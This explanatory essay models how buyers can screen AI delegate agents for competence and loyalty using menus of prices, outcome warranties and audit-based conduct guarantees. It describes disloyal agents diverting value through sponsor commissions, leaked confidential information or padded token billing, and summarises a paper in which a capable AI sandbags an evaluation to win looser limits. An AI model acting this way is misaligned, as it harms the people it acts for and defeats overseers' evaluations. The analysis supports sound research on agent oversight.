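# Screening AI agents for competence and loyalty when the two traits are correlated

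## What does it mean to screen AI agents for competence and loyalty?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a general instruction and works out the steps itself, such as searching, comparing offers, writing messages and paying. A *delegate* is an AI agent that negotiates or buys on a buyer's behalf, and the *vendor* is the firm that offers the delegate and signs the contract. The buyer cares about two traits. *Competence* is how much value the delegate can obtain in a deal. *Loyalty* is whether it uses that competence for the buyer rather than for its vendor, a sponsor or the other side. The buyer cannot see either trait when choosing a delegate. One solution from economics is *screening*, in which the buyer offers a set of contracts, lets each vendor pick one, and infers the hidden traits from that choice.

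Two hidden traits are harder to deal with than one. Suppose a dental practice tells its delegate to lease a scanner. The best lease would leave the practice 100 units better off, but the delegate signs one that leaves it 60 units better off. It may have missed a cheaper lessor or misread the maintenance clause. Or it may have found the cheaper lessor but chosen a more expensive one because that lessor pays the delegate's vendor a commission. The practice ends up with the same lease either way, but fixing one fault does nothing for the other. More skill would fix the missed offer, but if the delegate is working for the lessor, more skill may only help it divert more value.

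Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, describe failures of both competence and loyalty in AI agents that shop for people. An agent with an imperfect picture of someone's preferences buys a worse bundle, much as if the person had made a mistake. They also cite bargaining experiments by Zhu and colleagues that found "large disparities" between AI agents in their ability to get the best deals. On loyalty, an agent may lean systematically towards certain marketplaces, or a third party may manipulate its choices.

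The evidence on divided loyalty is patchier. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a stress test of shopping agents on synthetic data, cites earlier studies of sponsorship bias, so it is not the first. In one of those studies, Salvi and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people. An AI that argued for randomly sponsored e-books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. Yet when participants could keep the book or take a dollar, the researchers found no significant drop in the share of the persuaded group who kept it, so the steering is better established than the harm. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models and found that a thirty-token instruction from the user removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all of them, though it identifies harmful sponsored products as the exception that matters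 for policy. A buyer has little need to screen for disloyalty that a one-line instruction corrects, so screening matters for the disloyalty that remains despite the buyer's instructions.

### Loyalty in agency law

Lawyers have long treated loyalty as a duty distinct from skill. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the common law of agency to AI. This law governs relationships in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Job candidates know more about their own abilities than employers do, and buyers of AI agents face the same disadvantage, especially when the task is new. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, in which the terms on offer attract the wrong agents. After hiring, the principal also faces moral hazard, in which it cannot tell whether the agent did the work well.

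The duty of loyalty answers a different worry, that an able agent will exploit its position. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, forbids an agent four things:

- to take a material benefit from transactions made for the principal;
- to support the adverse party in such a transaction;
- to compete with the principal or help its competitors;
- to use the principal's property or confidential information for itself or a third party.

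The commission on the scanner lease falls under the first prohibition. If the delegate also told the lessor how much the practice could afford, that would fall under the fourth.

Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that present AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, which is the main cause of disloyalty in people. The concern is that for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents, and an agent might use a customer's confidential information to produce targeted marketing or train new models. An agent can therefore act against its buyer's interests without pursuing its own. Kolt concludes that AI agents do not by default show the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents, at least not towards their users. The duty of loyalty also doesn't bind the software itself, because the Restatement recognises only individuals, organisations and other bodies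 with legal capacity as agents, so a buyer can hold the vendor, but not the software, to a contract.

Screening may still be needed even if there is a legal duty of loyalty. Kolt argues that users may not know a conflict of interest exists, and that no set of instructions covers every occasion on which an agent could act against them. He offers these as reasons for wanting the duty, but they are also reasons to doubt that it would be enough, since a duty is hard to enforce if the buyer can't tell when it has been broken. Even then, a contract that disloyal vendors would rather not sign has some use for screening.

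Competence and loyalty also seem to develop separately in training. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of how to train language-model agents to protect the party they act for, found that training for capability alone did not carry over to loyalty. It argues that this is because loyalty depends on a relationship and a role, which ordinary capability training never presents to the model. It also distinguishes loyalty from refusal, because an agent that withholds everything reveals nothing to the other side but still fails to serve the party it acts for.

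### Screening with one hidden trait

We first assume that every delegate is loyal. Vendors differ only in skill, and each knows its own. A skilled delegate is worth 100 to the buyer, costs its vendor 20 to run and fails in 5% of jobs. An unskilled one is worth 60, costs 10 and fails in 20%. A job fails if its result falls below an agreed standard, which an outsider can verify. Half of the vendors offer each kind. The buyer meets one vendor and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Both sides care only about their average gain.

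A buyer who can set only a price has two sensible offers, 10 and 20. At 10, only unskilled vendors accept, since a skilled one would lose 10 on every job. This is the "lemons" problem that Akerlof described in the used-car market, where good sellers leave because buyers will not pay for quality they cannot see. At 20, both kinds accept. Economists call this *pooling*, or bunching, because different types take the same contract, and the buyer learns nothing from the acceptance. The unskilled vendor earns 10 more than its cost. That surplus is an *information rent*, the amount a vendor can keep because the buyer does not know the vendor's type. The buyer still prefers pooling because its average gain is 60, compared with 25 at the lower price.

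Suppose the buyer now offers a *menu*, a set of contracts from which the vendor chooses one. One contract pays 25 and requires the vendor to pay the buyer 100 if the job fails. The other pays 10 and has no warranty.

| Vendor's average profit | Price 25, warranty of 100 | Price 10, no warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 25 − 5 − 20 = 0 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Unskilled | 25 − 20 − 10 = −5 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

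The skilled vendor chooses the warranty and the unskilled one chooses the plain contract. This is called *separation*, because different types choose different contracts and so reveal their type. Separation requires two kinds of condition. A *participation constraint* requires that a type do at least as well with its contract as with none. Both vendors just meet this constraint, since each gains zero and is indifferent between accepting and declining. An *incentive constraint* requires that a type not prefer the contract meant for another, and both rows of the table satisfy it. The buyer's average gain rises from 60 to 65 because the unskilled vendor no longer earns a rent.

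The menu works because each extra unit of warranty costs the skilled vendor less, 0.05 on average compared with 0.20 for the unskilled vendor. To break even with a warranty of size W, the skilled vendor needs a price of 20 + 0.05W and the unskilled vendor needs 10 + 0.20W. These two prices are equal at only one warranty size, about 67, a property economists call *single crossing*. For any larger warranty, the buyer can offer a price that the skilled vendor accepts but at which the unskilled vendor would lose money.

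Below the crossing point, the buyer must pay extra to separate skilled vendors from unskilled ones. Suppose no vendor can pay back more than 40. The skilled vendor then needs 22 to take the warranty contract, and an unskilled vendor that took the same contract would make 22 − 8 − 10 = 4. To keep the unskilled vendor on the plain contract, the buyer must raise the plain price from 10 to 14, which gives that vendor a rent of 4. In general, the rent is 10 − 0.15W until it reaches zero.

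In this example, the menu brings in no more money than a single contract at the crossing point, which would also leave both vendors with no rent. But with the menu, the buyer also learns which delegate they have hired, which is useful when they can still decide how large a purchase to entrust to it.

In screening, the uninformed buyer moves first by offering a menu, and the vendor responds. In *signalling*, the informed vendor moves first, for example by publishing benchmark scores or paying for a certificate before any buyer asks. The signal is informative only if it would be more expensive for a poor vendor to send. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies both ideas to networks in which AI agents hire one another. In its opening example, a planning agent needs a summary of a contract's indemnification clauses and hires an agent that advertises exactly this skill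 in a registry. The hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model and returns fluent legal prose that does not reliably track which party indemnifies which. Asking the agent about its ability would not have helped, since a weak agent can claim the skill as easily as a strong one. The paper credits signalling to Spence (1973) and screening to Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), adds reputation as a third remedy, and finds none of the three in current agent protocols.

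*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) uses "screening" more broadly, for any effort by an organisation to learn about a model before adopting it, including benchmark tests and adversarial attacks. These tests examine the delegate itself, whereas a menu relies on what the vendor stands to gain or lose. A buyer can use both, but "screening" below has its narrower meaning.

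### Four types of delegate

A delegate's *type* is its combination of competence and loyalty, and there are four types. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and are included only so that readers can check the later arguments.

| Type | Value to buyer | Side income | Running cost | Chance of a verifiable failure | Chance that an audit reports a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
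| Skilled-disloyal | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Unskilled-loyal | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | 45 | 15 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

*Side income* is what a disloyal delegate or its vendor gains by diverting value from the buyer, such as a commission, a sponsor's fee, or data it can resell. In the table, the skilled-disloyal delegate takes 40 out of 100 and the unskilled-disloyal one takes 15 out of 60. Side income equals the buyer's loss in both cases, so disloyalty transfers value without destroying any, though real diversion probably wastes some. The two loyal rows represent the vendors in the warranty example.

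The middle two rows repeat the scanner lease example. The skilled-disloyal delegate and the unskilled-loyal one each leave the buyer 60 better off, so a buyer who looks only at the value of the deal cannot tell them apart. But their vendors are in very different positions, because the skilled-disloyal delegate's vendor collects 40 from elsewhere and spends 20, so it would come out ahead even if the buyer paid it nothing.

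The last two columns matter for two contract terms. An *outcome guarantee*, like the warranty above, pays the buyer if the result falls below an agreed, verifiable standard. A *conduct guarantee* pays the buyer if an audit finds that the delegate served someone else. Audits in the example wrongly report a breach by 2% of loyal delegates and miss most of the disloyal ones. Either guarantee separates the types better when their chances of triggering it differ more, and the two skilled types' chances of failure differ by only 0.02.

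Treating loyalty as part of an agent's type is a modelling choice. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) model a client who observes neither the agent's type θ, which may have several dimensions, nor its action *a*. The job produces an uncertain value Z(θ, *a*), and the contract can base payment only on Z. The agent receives that payment less its costs, and either side can decline the contract and receive zero. In their model, a higher type means a more capable agent, while acting against the client is part of the hidden action, as when an agent writes needlessly long answers because it bills by the token. The four-type example instead assumes that training, hidden instructions and the vendor's commercial deals have fixed the delegate's loyalty before the buyer arrives, and that the vendor knows the result. Neither assumption is safe,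 because vendors can rewrite hidden instructions after signing and may not fully know what their models do.

Half of the available delegates are skilled and half are loyal, and the correlation *r* between the traits measures how much the two halves overlap. If each trait is scored 1 when the delegate has it and 0 otherwise, each score has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and the covariance of the two is the share of skilled-loyal delegates minus 1/4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives *r* = 4 × (share of skilled-loyal) − 1, so that share is (1 + *r*)/4. Since exactly half of the delegates have each trait, the share of unskilled-disloyal ones is also (1 + *r*)/4, and each of the two mixed types has a share of (1 − *r*)/4.

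| Type | *r* = −0.6 | *r* = 0 | *r* = +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Skilled-disloyal | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Unskilled-loyal | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Unskilled-disloyal | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The correlation *r* makes little difference to a buyer who hires at random, since the average value of a delegate rises only from 62.5 at *r* = −0.6 to 70 at *r* = +0.6. It matters much more to a buyer who can see skill but not loyalty, because the loyal share of skilled delegates is (1 + *r*)/2, which rises from one in five at the left of the table to four in five at the right.

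### The nearest existing models

A short search found no published model that combines AI delegates, two imperfectly correlated hidden traits and a menu of prices and guarantees, though one may exist. The argument from here on therefore combines results on related problems.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper, is the most closely related work. It studies an AI whose capability and bias are both unknown to the person who deploys it. In one example, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1. The human wants the AI to choose θ, but the AI prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Its capability *c* is the highest action it can take. After seeing an evaluation score, the human sets a cap on the AI's actions, such as a spending limit. A capable AI can do badly on purpose in the evaluation (sandbagging), but a weak one cannot fake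 a high score. If the human knew *b* and *c*, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − *b* and *c*.

If more capable AIs are less biased, with *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*, the best cap is 0.9 for an AI with *c* = 1 and 0.6 for one with *c* = 0.6. An AI that sandbagged would only get a tighter cap, so the human does as well with the evaluation as with full knowledge. If bias instead rises with capability, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1, the best cap is 0.7 at *c* = 1 but 0.78 at *c* = 0.8, so the stronger AI gains by posing as the weaker one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this second case the human can do no better than setting one common cap (pooling), so the evaluation doesn't help.

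That result suggests that whether screening works at all can depend on the sign of the correlation, but it does not carry over directly. In the example, capability determines bias exactly, so the two hidden traits are effectively one, and the two cases resemble the extremes *r* = +1 and *r* = −1 with nothing in between. The human also screens only by deciding what to permit, without prices or guarantees, and deals with the AI directly rather than through a vendor.

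Other papers are less closely related. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) models a labour market in which each agent has an unobservable ability at each task, and employers learn about it from the results of earlier jobs. The model does not include loyalty as a hidden trait. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the approach of Bergemann and colleagues to relationships that unfold over time, and cites Fudenberg and Liang (2026) on delegation to an AI of unknown alignment and Meng and Tian (2013) on contracts with several hidden characteristics. Tian's general framework gives an agent a private objective, capability, beliefs and information, but for the optimal contract Tian reduces the hidden information to a single number.

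## Why do two hidden traits make pooling common?

Economists often reduce hidden information to a single number, as Tian does, because one number puts all the types in order. With two traits, there is usually no such order. A skilled-disloyal vendor ranks above an unskilled-loyal one on skill and below it on loyalty, and the buyer can't tell from either ranking which of them will want which contract. *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, Rochet and Stole's survey of the field, attributes the difficulty to this missing order rather than the number of traits.

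Most of the theory concerns a firm that offers a menu of products to customers with hidden tastes. In the delegate market, the buyer writes the menu and the vendors choose from it, but the logic of choosing is the same. A "low" type in this literature is one that would gain little from any contract on the menu.

### Temptation between distant types

Suppose three loyal vendors have delegates that fail in 5%, 10% and 20% of jobs, and the 10% vendor does not want the larger warranty meant for the 5% vendor because the higher price would not cover the extra payouts. The 20% vendor pays out twice as often as the 10% vendor, so switching from the 10% vendor's contract to the 5% vendor's appeals to it even less. If it also prefers its own contract to the 10% vendor's, it cannot prefer the 5% vendor's. The buyer therefore only has to check whether each type prefers the contract meant for the next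 more reliable type. With ten types, nine checks are normally enough, instead of the 90 needed to compare each type's contract with the other nine.

The order also determines each type's rent, which equals the rent of the type below it plus the extra it would earn by posing as that type. The buyer can work out these rents first and then choose each type's contract separately.

Suppose the delegates on offer are skilled and loyal, unskilled and loyal, or unskilled and disloyal, and the buyer wants only the loyal ones. The buyer writes a warranty contract for the skilled, loyal type and an audit contract for the unskilled, loyal type.

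| Vendor's average profit, including side income | Warranty contract: price 24, outcome guarantee of 80 | Audit contract: price 12, conduct guarantee of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | 24 − 4 − 20 = 0 | 12 − 2 − 20 = −10 |
| Unskilled-loyal | 24 − 16 − 10 = −2 | 12 − 2 − 10 = 0 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | 24 − 28 − 10 + 15 = 1 | 12 − 30 − 10 + 15 = −13 |

The unskilled-disloyal vendor makes a profit of 1 on the warranty contract, which the buyer wrote for the skilled-loyal vendor. The disloyal vendor's side income covers the payouts on failed jobs, and the warranty contract has no audit. A buyer who compared only types that differ in one trait would miss this problem, because the unskilled-loyal vendor does not want the warranty contract and the unskilled-disloyal vendor does not want the audit contract.

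Which vendor is tempted to take a contract meant for another also depends on the contracts the buyer offers. Suppose the skilled-disloyal vendor is again a possibility, and the buyer pays the skilled-loyal vendor just enough to break even. With an outcome guarantee of 100, the price is 25, and the skilled-disloyal vendor would make 38 on that contract while the unskilled-loyal vendor would lose 5. With a conduct guarantee of 600, the price is 32, and the skilled-disloyal vendor would lose 8 while the unskilled-loyal vendor would make 10. The buyer therefore has to work out the best contracts and the binding incentive constraints together, because each depends on the other.

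Rochet and Stole give the general rule for rents when types have no fixed order. Each possible chain of types starts from having no contract and ends at the type in question. Each step adds how much more the next type would earn on the previous type's contract than the previous type does. A type's rent is the largest total over all such chains. Changing one contract can change which chain has the largest total, so the buyer has to solve for contracts and rents together.

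This does not always hurt the party that writes the menu. In one of the survey's examples, a firm sells two goods to two kinds of customer. If their tastes are different enough, neither kind wants the bundle meant for the other, so the firm can sell each its ideal bundle at full value. The firm could not do this if customers could be ranked on a single scale. Problems arise when types are similar enough to want each other's bundles but too different to rank.

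### Why some types get no contract

Armstrong showed in *Multiproduct Nonlinear Pricing* (1996) that a firm facing several hidden traits typically gains by turning some customers away. A simple case shows why. Suppose a firm sells one product that costs nothing to make. Customers value it at 2 + *x*, where *x* ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone buys at a price of 2. If the firm raises the price by *e*, it loses a share *e* of its customers, and its revenue per potential customer is

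(2 + *e*)(1 − *e*) = 2 − *e* − *e*².

Any increase loses money, so the firm serves everyone.

Now let customers value the product at 2 + *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are independent and each ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Every customer is a point in a unit square. After a price rise of *e*, the firm loses only the customers for whom *x* + *y* is below *e*. They fill a small triangle in one corner of the square, with area *e*²/2, so revenue becomes

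(2 + *e*)(1 − *e*²/2) = 2 + *e* − *e*² − *e*³/2.

When *e* is small, the gain of *e* is much larger than the loss of about *e*². Raising the price by 0.1 drives away 0.5% of customers and lifts revenue from 2 to about 2.09. Revenue peaks at about 2.21, when the price rise is about 0.39 and excludes 7.5% of customers. Excluding some customers raises revenue because very few are at the bottom on both traits.

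The result depends on that thin corner. Rochet and Stole rotate the square 45 degrees, so that a whole side faces the low end. A price rise then excludes a strip of types whose area is proportional to *e*, as in the one-trait case, and exclusion can disappear. They conclude that exclusion comes from the distribution of types, not from having several traits. The four delegate types have no thin corner either, because a buyer who excludes one of them loses that type's whole share of the market.

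### Why the middle types share a contract

In *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, Rochet and Choné (1998) studied a firm that sells a product with several qualities to customers who differ in how much they value each one. They found that the firm excludes the types at the bottom of the market and pools many of the types just above them. Assuming a reasonably smooth distribution of types is usually enough to rule out pooling when customers differ in one trait, but not when they differ in several.

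Pooling is common because participation and incentives conflict. Suppose a product has two qualities, and customers' tastes for each are spread evenly from 1 to 2, so that the customers fill a square. The firm wants to serve as many customers as possible while leaving no surplus to those along the square's two low edges, who care little about at least one quality. If this were the only consideration, the customers with no surplus would form an L-shaped region along both edges.

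Customers' choices rule out the L. Suppose one customer has tastes (1, 1.3), another has tastes (1.3, 1), and neither can gain from any product on the menu. A customer halfway between them, with tastes (1.15, 1.15), values every product at the average of what those two would pay, so this customer cannot gain either. The region with no surplus must therefore contain the straight line between any two of its points, which an L does not. This is an example of a *second-order incentive condition*, which requires customers' surplus to be a convex (upward-curving) function of their tastes.

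As a compromise, the firm draws a straight boundary across the corner and pools customers in a band above it. The table shows the results of Rochet and Choné's formulas for this square, assuming a product costs half the sum of its squared qualities.

| Sum of the two tastes | Share of customers | What they buy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.39 | 7.5% | Nothing (exclusion) |
| 2.39 to 2.82 | 25.8% | Equal amounts of both qualities, set by the sum alone (pooling) |
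| Above 2.82 | 66.7% | A different product for each type (separation) |

A customer with tastes (1.1, 1.5) and one with tastes (1.5, 1.1) both fall in the middle band because each pair sums to 2.6. If the firm could see their tastes, it would make each customer a product whose qualities equal those tastes. Instead both get the same product, with about 0.62 of each quality. The excluded share matches the one-product example above because the firm treats customers near the bottom as if only the sum of their tastes mattered. This is Rochet and Choné's 1998 solution. They checked one of the conditions in the top region by computer but did not prove it.

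Some earlier examples had no pooling. In one, tastes fill a quarter disc with its corner at zero, and every binding constraint runs along a straight line from that corner. Rochet and Choné show that moving the quarter disc away from zero by any amount produces pooling. Examples without pooling are therefore fragile, at least among models with a continuous range of types and as many contract terms as traits.

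Economists still use this three-part pattern. Aryal and Zincenko (2026) build a statistical method on it in *Identification and Estimation of Multidimensional Screening*. Many types buy each pooled product, so sales data should show unusually large groups of customers at those products. An analyst who wrongly fitted a one-trait model could overstate welfare and understate how much customers keep hidden. Aryal and Zincenko test the method on simulated data, so they have not yet shown that a real market follows the pattern. They also note that the model typically has no closed-form solution. Rochet (2024) returned to the subject in a review, *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*.

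### What a single guarantee can reveal

Rochet and Choné give the firm one quality to adjust for every taste. A buyer of delegates may have fewer terms than traits, and then some pooling follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a contract has a price *P* and one guarantee of size *G*, which a vendor's delegate triggers with probability *z*. The vendor's average profit is

*P* − *zG* − running cost + side income.

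The vendor's running cost and side income are the same under two such contracts, so its choice between them depends only on *z*, which sets the expected cost of the guarantee. The *index problem* is that vendors with the same index, here *z*, make the same choice even if they differ in everything else.

The conduct guarantee cannot separate the two loyal vendors. Both have an index of 0.02, meaning they need 2 more in price for every extra 100 of guarantee, so they rank the contracts identically whatever prices the buyer sets. The outcome guarantee is only slightly better at separating the two skilled vendors, whose indices are 0.05 and 0.07.

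Rochet and Stole describe the same problem in financial markets, where a market maker sells a risky asset to investors. One investor may want to buy because they have good news about the asset, and another because they hold too little of it to hedge their other risks. Only a weighted difference between the two traits affects how much an investor buys at each price, so the market maker cannot tell the informed investor from the hedger.

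Running costs and side income affect only whether a vendor accepts any contract at all. Rochet and Stole treat traits of this kind as a separate class, because such a trait adds the same amount to a type's payoff under every contract. Even with one such trait and one ordinary trait, their models often produce pooling among the lower types under ordinary distributions. They also mention that turning some applicants away at random might avoid the problem. A vendor with a large side income loses more when turned away, so it would accept a lower price for a better chance of being hired. But this fails if a rejected vendor can keep reapplying anonymously until the buyer accepts it.

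### A model in which separation wins

*Screening Workers for Ability and Motivation* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2016) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, a firm that doesn't know a worker's ability or motivation always prefers to hire every type and give each a different contract, as long as such a menu is feasible. Besides the wage, each contract sets only the amount of effort the worker must supply.

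Barigozzi and Burani, in *Bidimensional Screening with Intrinsically Motivated Workers*, a working paper on the same problem, set out the model. A worker who supplies effort *e* for a wage *w* gets

*w* − ½θ*e*² + γ*e*,

and the firm gets *e* − *w*. Able workers have θ = 1 and less able ones have a higher θ. Motivated workers enjoy the work, so their γ is above zero, while for the others it is zero. A small increase in effort costs the worker θ*e* − γ per unit, and this cost is the index on which the worker's choice depends.

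With only four types, the index can take four different values. If θ is 1.5 for less able workers and γ is 0.2 for motivated ones, then at an effort of 1 the marginal cost is 0.8 for able and motivated workers, 1.0 for able and unmotivated ones, 1.3 for less able and motivated ones, and 1.5 for those who are neither. One term can then separate all four types. If γ rises to 0.5, the two middle types both have a marginal cost of 1.0. In the working paper, the firm must pool these two types whenever the gaps in ability and motivation are close to each other, not only when they are equal. With a continuous range of types, many combinations of θ and γ would always share an index.

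But having few types does not guarantee separation. Barigozzi and Burani cite two other models with few types and one contract term. In Armstrong's 1999 model of a regulated monopoly with hidden costs and hidden demand, some types always pool. In Olivella and Schroyen's 2013 model of insurance customers who differ in risk and in risk aversion, the insurer never fully separates the types. Barigozzi and Burani attribute the pooling in Armstrong's model to participation constraints that do not follow the natural ranking of types. In their own model, if the least able and least motivated worker accepts a contract, every other type also gains from taking part. The able and motivated workers, whom the firm most wants, gain the most from the job.

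The delegate market lacks this alignment. The skilled-disloyal vendor gains most from being hired because its side income is large, and that income comes at the buyer's expense. In Barigozzi and Burani's model, by contrast, motivation makes a worker more useful to the firm. The firm can also observe effort and write it into the contract, while the buyer of a delegate sees only whether a job failed and what an audit reported.

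| Assumption | Rochet and Choné | Barigozzi and Burani | Four-type delegate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Continuous range | Four | Four |
| Terms besides price | As many as traits | One, observable effort | One or two guarantees |
| Who gains most from a contract | Customers with strong tastes | Able and motivated workers | Skilled-disloyal vendors |
| Does the type matter to the menu's author beyond its choice? | No | No | Yes |

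### What carries over to buyers of delegates

These models apply only partly to a buyer of delegates, as the last row of the table shows. In Rochet and Choné's model and Armstrong's 1996 model, the firm earns the price minus the cost of the product, whoever buys it. In Barigozzi and Burani's model, the firm likewise earns output minus the wage. Economists call this case *private values*. A buyer of a delegate faces *common values*, because the same contract brings in 100 before payment if the skilled-loyal vendor signs it and 60 if the skilled-disloyal vendor does. Armstrong and Rochet (1999) allow for common values, but in a model with a few types and as many contract terms as traits.

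Results that depend only on how people choose from a menu still apply. These include the index problem and the temptation between distant types, because a vendor compares contracts the same way whatever the buyer's aims. Results about which menu is best need a new argument. In Rochet and Choné's model, the firm pools its middle customers because separating them would be less profitable. A buyer that pools the two skilled vendors loses 40 on every job that goes to the disloyal one, so it has a stronger reason than that firm to pay for separation, if any menu can achieve it.

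Common values also change the effect of exclusion. Armstrong's firm turns away the customers who would have paid least. A buyer who lowers the price of a delegate loses the vendors with the least to gain, starting with the skilled-loyal vendor, which has a running cost of 20 and no side income. Suppose the traits are uncorrelated and the buyer can set only a price. At a price of 20, every vendor accepts and the buyer gains 46.25 on average. At 10, the skilled-loyal vendors leave and the average gain falls to 33.75. The buyer does best to pay 20 and pool all four types, which gives the skilled-disloyal vendor a profit of 40.

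## Which contract terms separate skilled-loyal from skilled-disloyal agents?

Suppose the buyer keeps offering a *plain contract*, with a price of 20 and no guarantee, and adds a second contract with guarantees and a higher price. The difference in price is the *premium*. A vendor's running cost and side income are the same under both contracts, so it moves to the guaranteed one if the premium covers what it expects to pay out under the guarantees.

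### Adding the guarantees one at a time

Under an outcome guarantee of 100, a vendor pays the buyer 100 if its delegate verifiably fails. The expected payment is 5 for the skilled-loyal type, 7 for the skilled-disloyal type, and 20 and 35 for the two unskilled types. At a premium of 10, both skilled types take the guaranteed contract and both unskilled types keep the plain one, so the guarantee screens for skill but not for loyalty. A premium of 6 would in principle attract only the skilled-loyal vendor. But to set it, the buyer would have to know that the two skilled types fail in 5% and 7% of jobs, and a small error in either figure would undo the separation.

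Now the buyer adds a conduct guarantee of 200 to the same contract.

| Type | Outcome guarantee of 100 | Conduct guarantee of 200 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Skilled-disloyal | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| Unskilled-loyal | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | 35 | 60 | 95 |

Any premium from 9 to just under 24 now attracts only the skilled-loyal vendor. The buyer needs both guarantees because the outcome guarantee keeps out the unskilled-loyal vendor and the conduct guarantee keeps out the skilled-disloyal one.

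In general, let *f* be a type's chance of failure and *a* its chance that an audit reports a breach. With an outcome guarantee of size *F* and a conduct guarantee of size *A*, the type expects to pay

*k* = *fF* + *aA*.

The premium *m* attracts the skilled-loyal vendor alone if

*k* of the skilled-loyal type ≤ *m* < *k* of every other type.

Such a premium exists only if the skilled-loyal vendor has the lowest expected payments. The width of the window depends on which vendor has the next-lowest, which in the table is the unskilled-loyal vendor. A larger conduct guarantee would not widen the window, because it raises both loyal vendors' payments equally. A larger outcome guarantee would widen it, but much more slowly above about 123, where the skilled-disloyal vendor becomes the one with the next-lowest expected payments.

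### Revealing a disloyal vendor and keeping it out

At the lowest workable premium, the buyer pays the skilled-loyal vendor 29 and gets 9 back on average. Every other vendor takes the plain contract at 20. If the traits are uncorrelated, the buyer learns which vendors are skilled and loyal, but the average gain is 46.25, the same as under pooling.

If vendors expect the buyer to use this information to reject anyone who chooses the plain contract, the skilled-disloyal vendor will compare the guaranteed contract with no job at all. At a price of 29, it would sign, because it would make 29 − 27 − 20 + 40 = 22. The unskilled vendors would still refuse. Offering the guaranteed contract alone would therefore again screen for skill but pool the loyal and disloyal skilled vendors.

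If the price just covers the skilled-loyal vendor's costs, the skilled-disloyal vendor stays out only when its expected guarantee payments exceed the skilled-loyal vendor's by more than 40, its entire side income. With an outcome guarantee of 100 and a conduct guarantee of *A*, the difference in expected payments is 2 + 0.08*A*, so *A* must exceed 475. If *A* is 500, the price has to be 35. The skilled-loyal vendor then breaks even, while the skilled-disloyal vendor would lose 2, the unskilled-loyal vendor 5 and the unskilled-disloyal vendor 145.

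When the traits are uncorrelated, only one vendor in four signs this contract, so a buyer who meets a single vendor gains 20 on average instead of 46.25. Excluding the other vendors makes more sense for a buyer who can keep looking at little cost.

### Audits that miss breaches or report false ones

These results depend heavily on the audit's 10% chance of catching the skilled-disloyal delegate. Skill may also help a delegate hide what it diverts, which would lower that chance. The next table keeps the guarantees at 100 and 200.

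| Chance that the audit catches the skilled-disloyal delegate | Its vendor's expected payments | Premiums that attract only the skilled-loyal vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 27 | 9 to just under 24 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 9 to just under 17 |
| 0.03 | 13 | 9 to just under 13 |
| 0.01 | 9 | None |

At 0.03, the buyer could make up for the weak audit by raising the conduct guarantee to 1,600, which restores the original difference of 18 between the two skilled vendors' expected payments. At 0.01, a larger guarantee makes matters worse, because the audit reports loyal delegates twice as often as skilled-disloyal ones. The buyer would be better off dropping the conduct guarantee.

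False findings narrow the window by raising its lower end. In the example, audits wrongly report 2% of loyal delegates, which accounts for 4 of the 9 that the skilled-loyal vendor expects to pay. At a 5% false-report rate, that vendor would need a premium of 15, and the window would run from there to just under 27. At 11%, it would expect to pay 27, as much as the skilled-disloyal vendor, and the window would close. A risk-averse vendor would need a higher premium than these averages, since one job in fifty brings it an undeserved bill of ten times its running cost.

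When the menu separates the types perfectly, only loyal vendors sign the guaranteed contract, so every breach that an audit reports under it is a false finding. The buyer must still collect the penalty, because if vendors expected the buyer to forgive such reports, only the outcome guarantee would count, and the skilled-disloyal vendor would sign too. The buyer also gains 200 from each finding, so a vendor has good reason to insist on an auditor whom the buyer does not control.

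### Authority as a contract term

Most contract terms a buyer can set concern the delegate's authority, such as its spending limit, its choice of sellers or its right to sign without approval. More authority gives a delegate more opportunity to divert value. This is a drawback of giving more authority to delegates whose vendors have accepted strict guarantees, though doing so seems natural.

Suppose the skilled-disloyal delegate can earn 15 more in side income under the guaranteed contract than under the plain one. Its vendor's net cost of moving to the guaranteed contract then falls from 27 to 12, so a premium of 15, which previously attracted only the skilled-loyal vendor, now attracts both. If *d* is the extra side income a type can earn under the guaranteed contract, separation requires the premium to stay below *k* − *d* for every type except the skilled-loyal one. Offsetting each unit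 of *d* requires raising the conduct guarantee by 12.5, because the audit's probability of reporting a delegate differs by 0.08 between the two skilled types.

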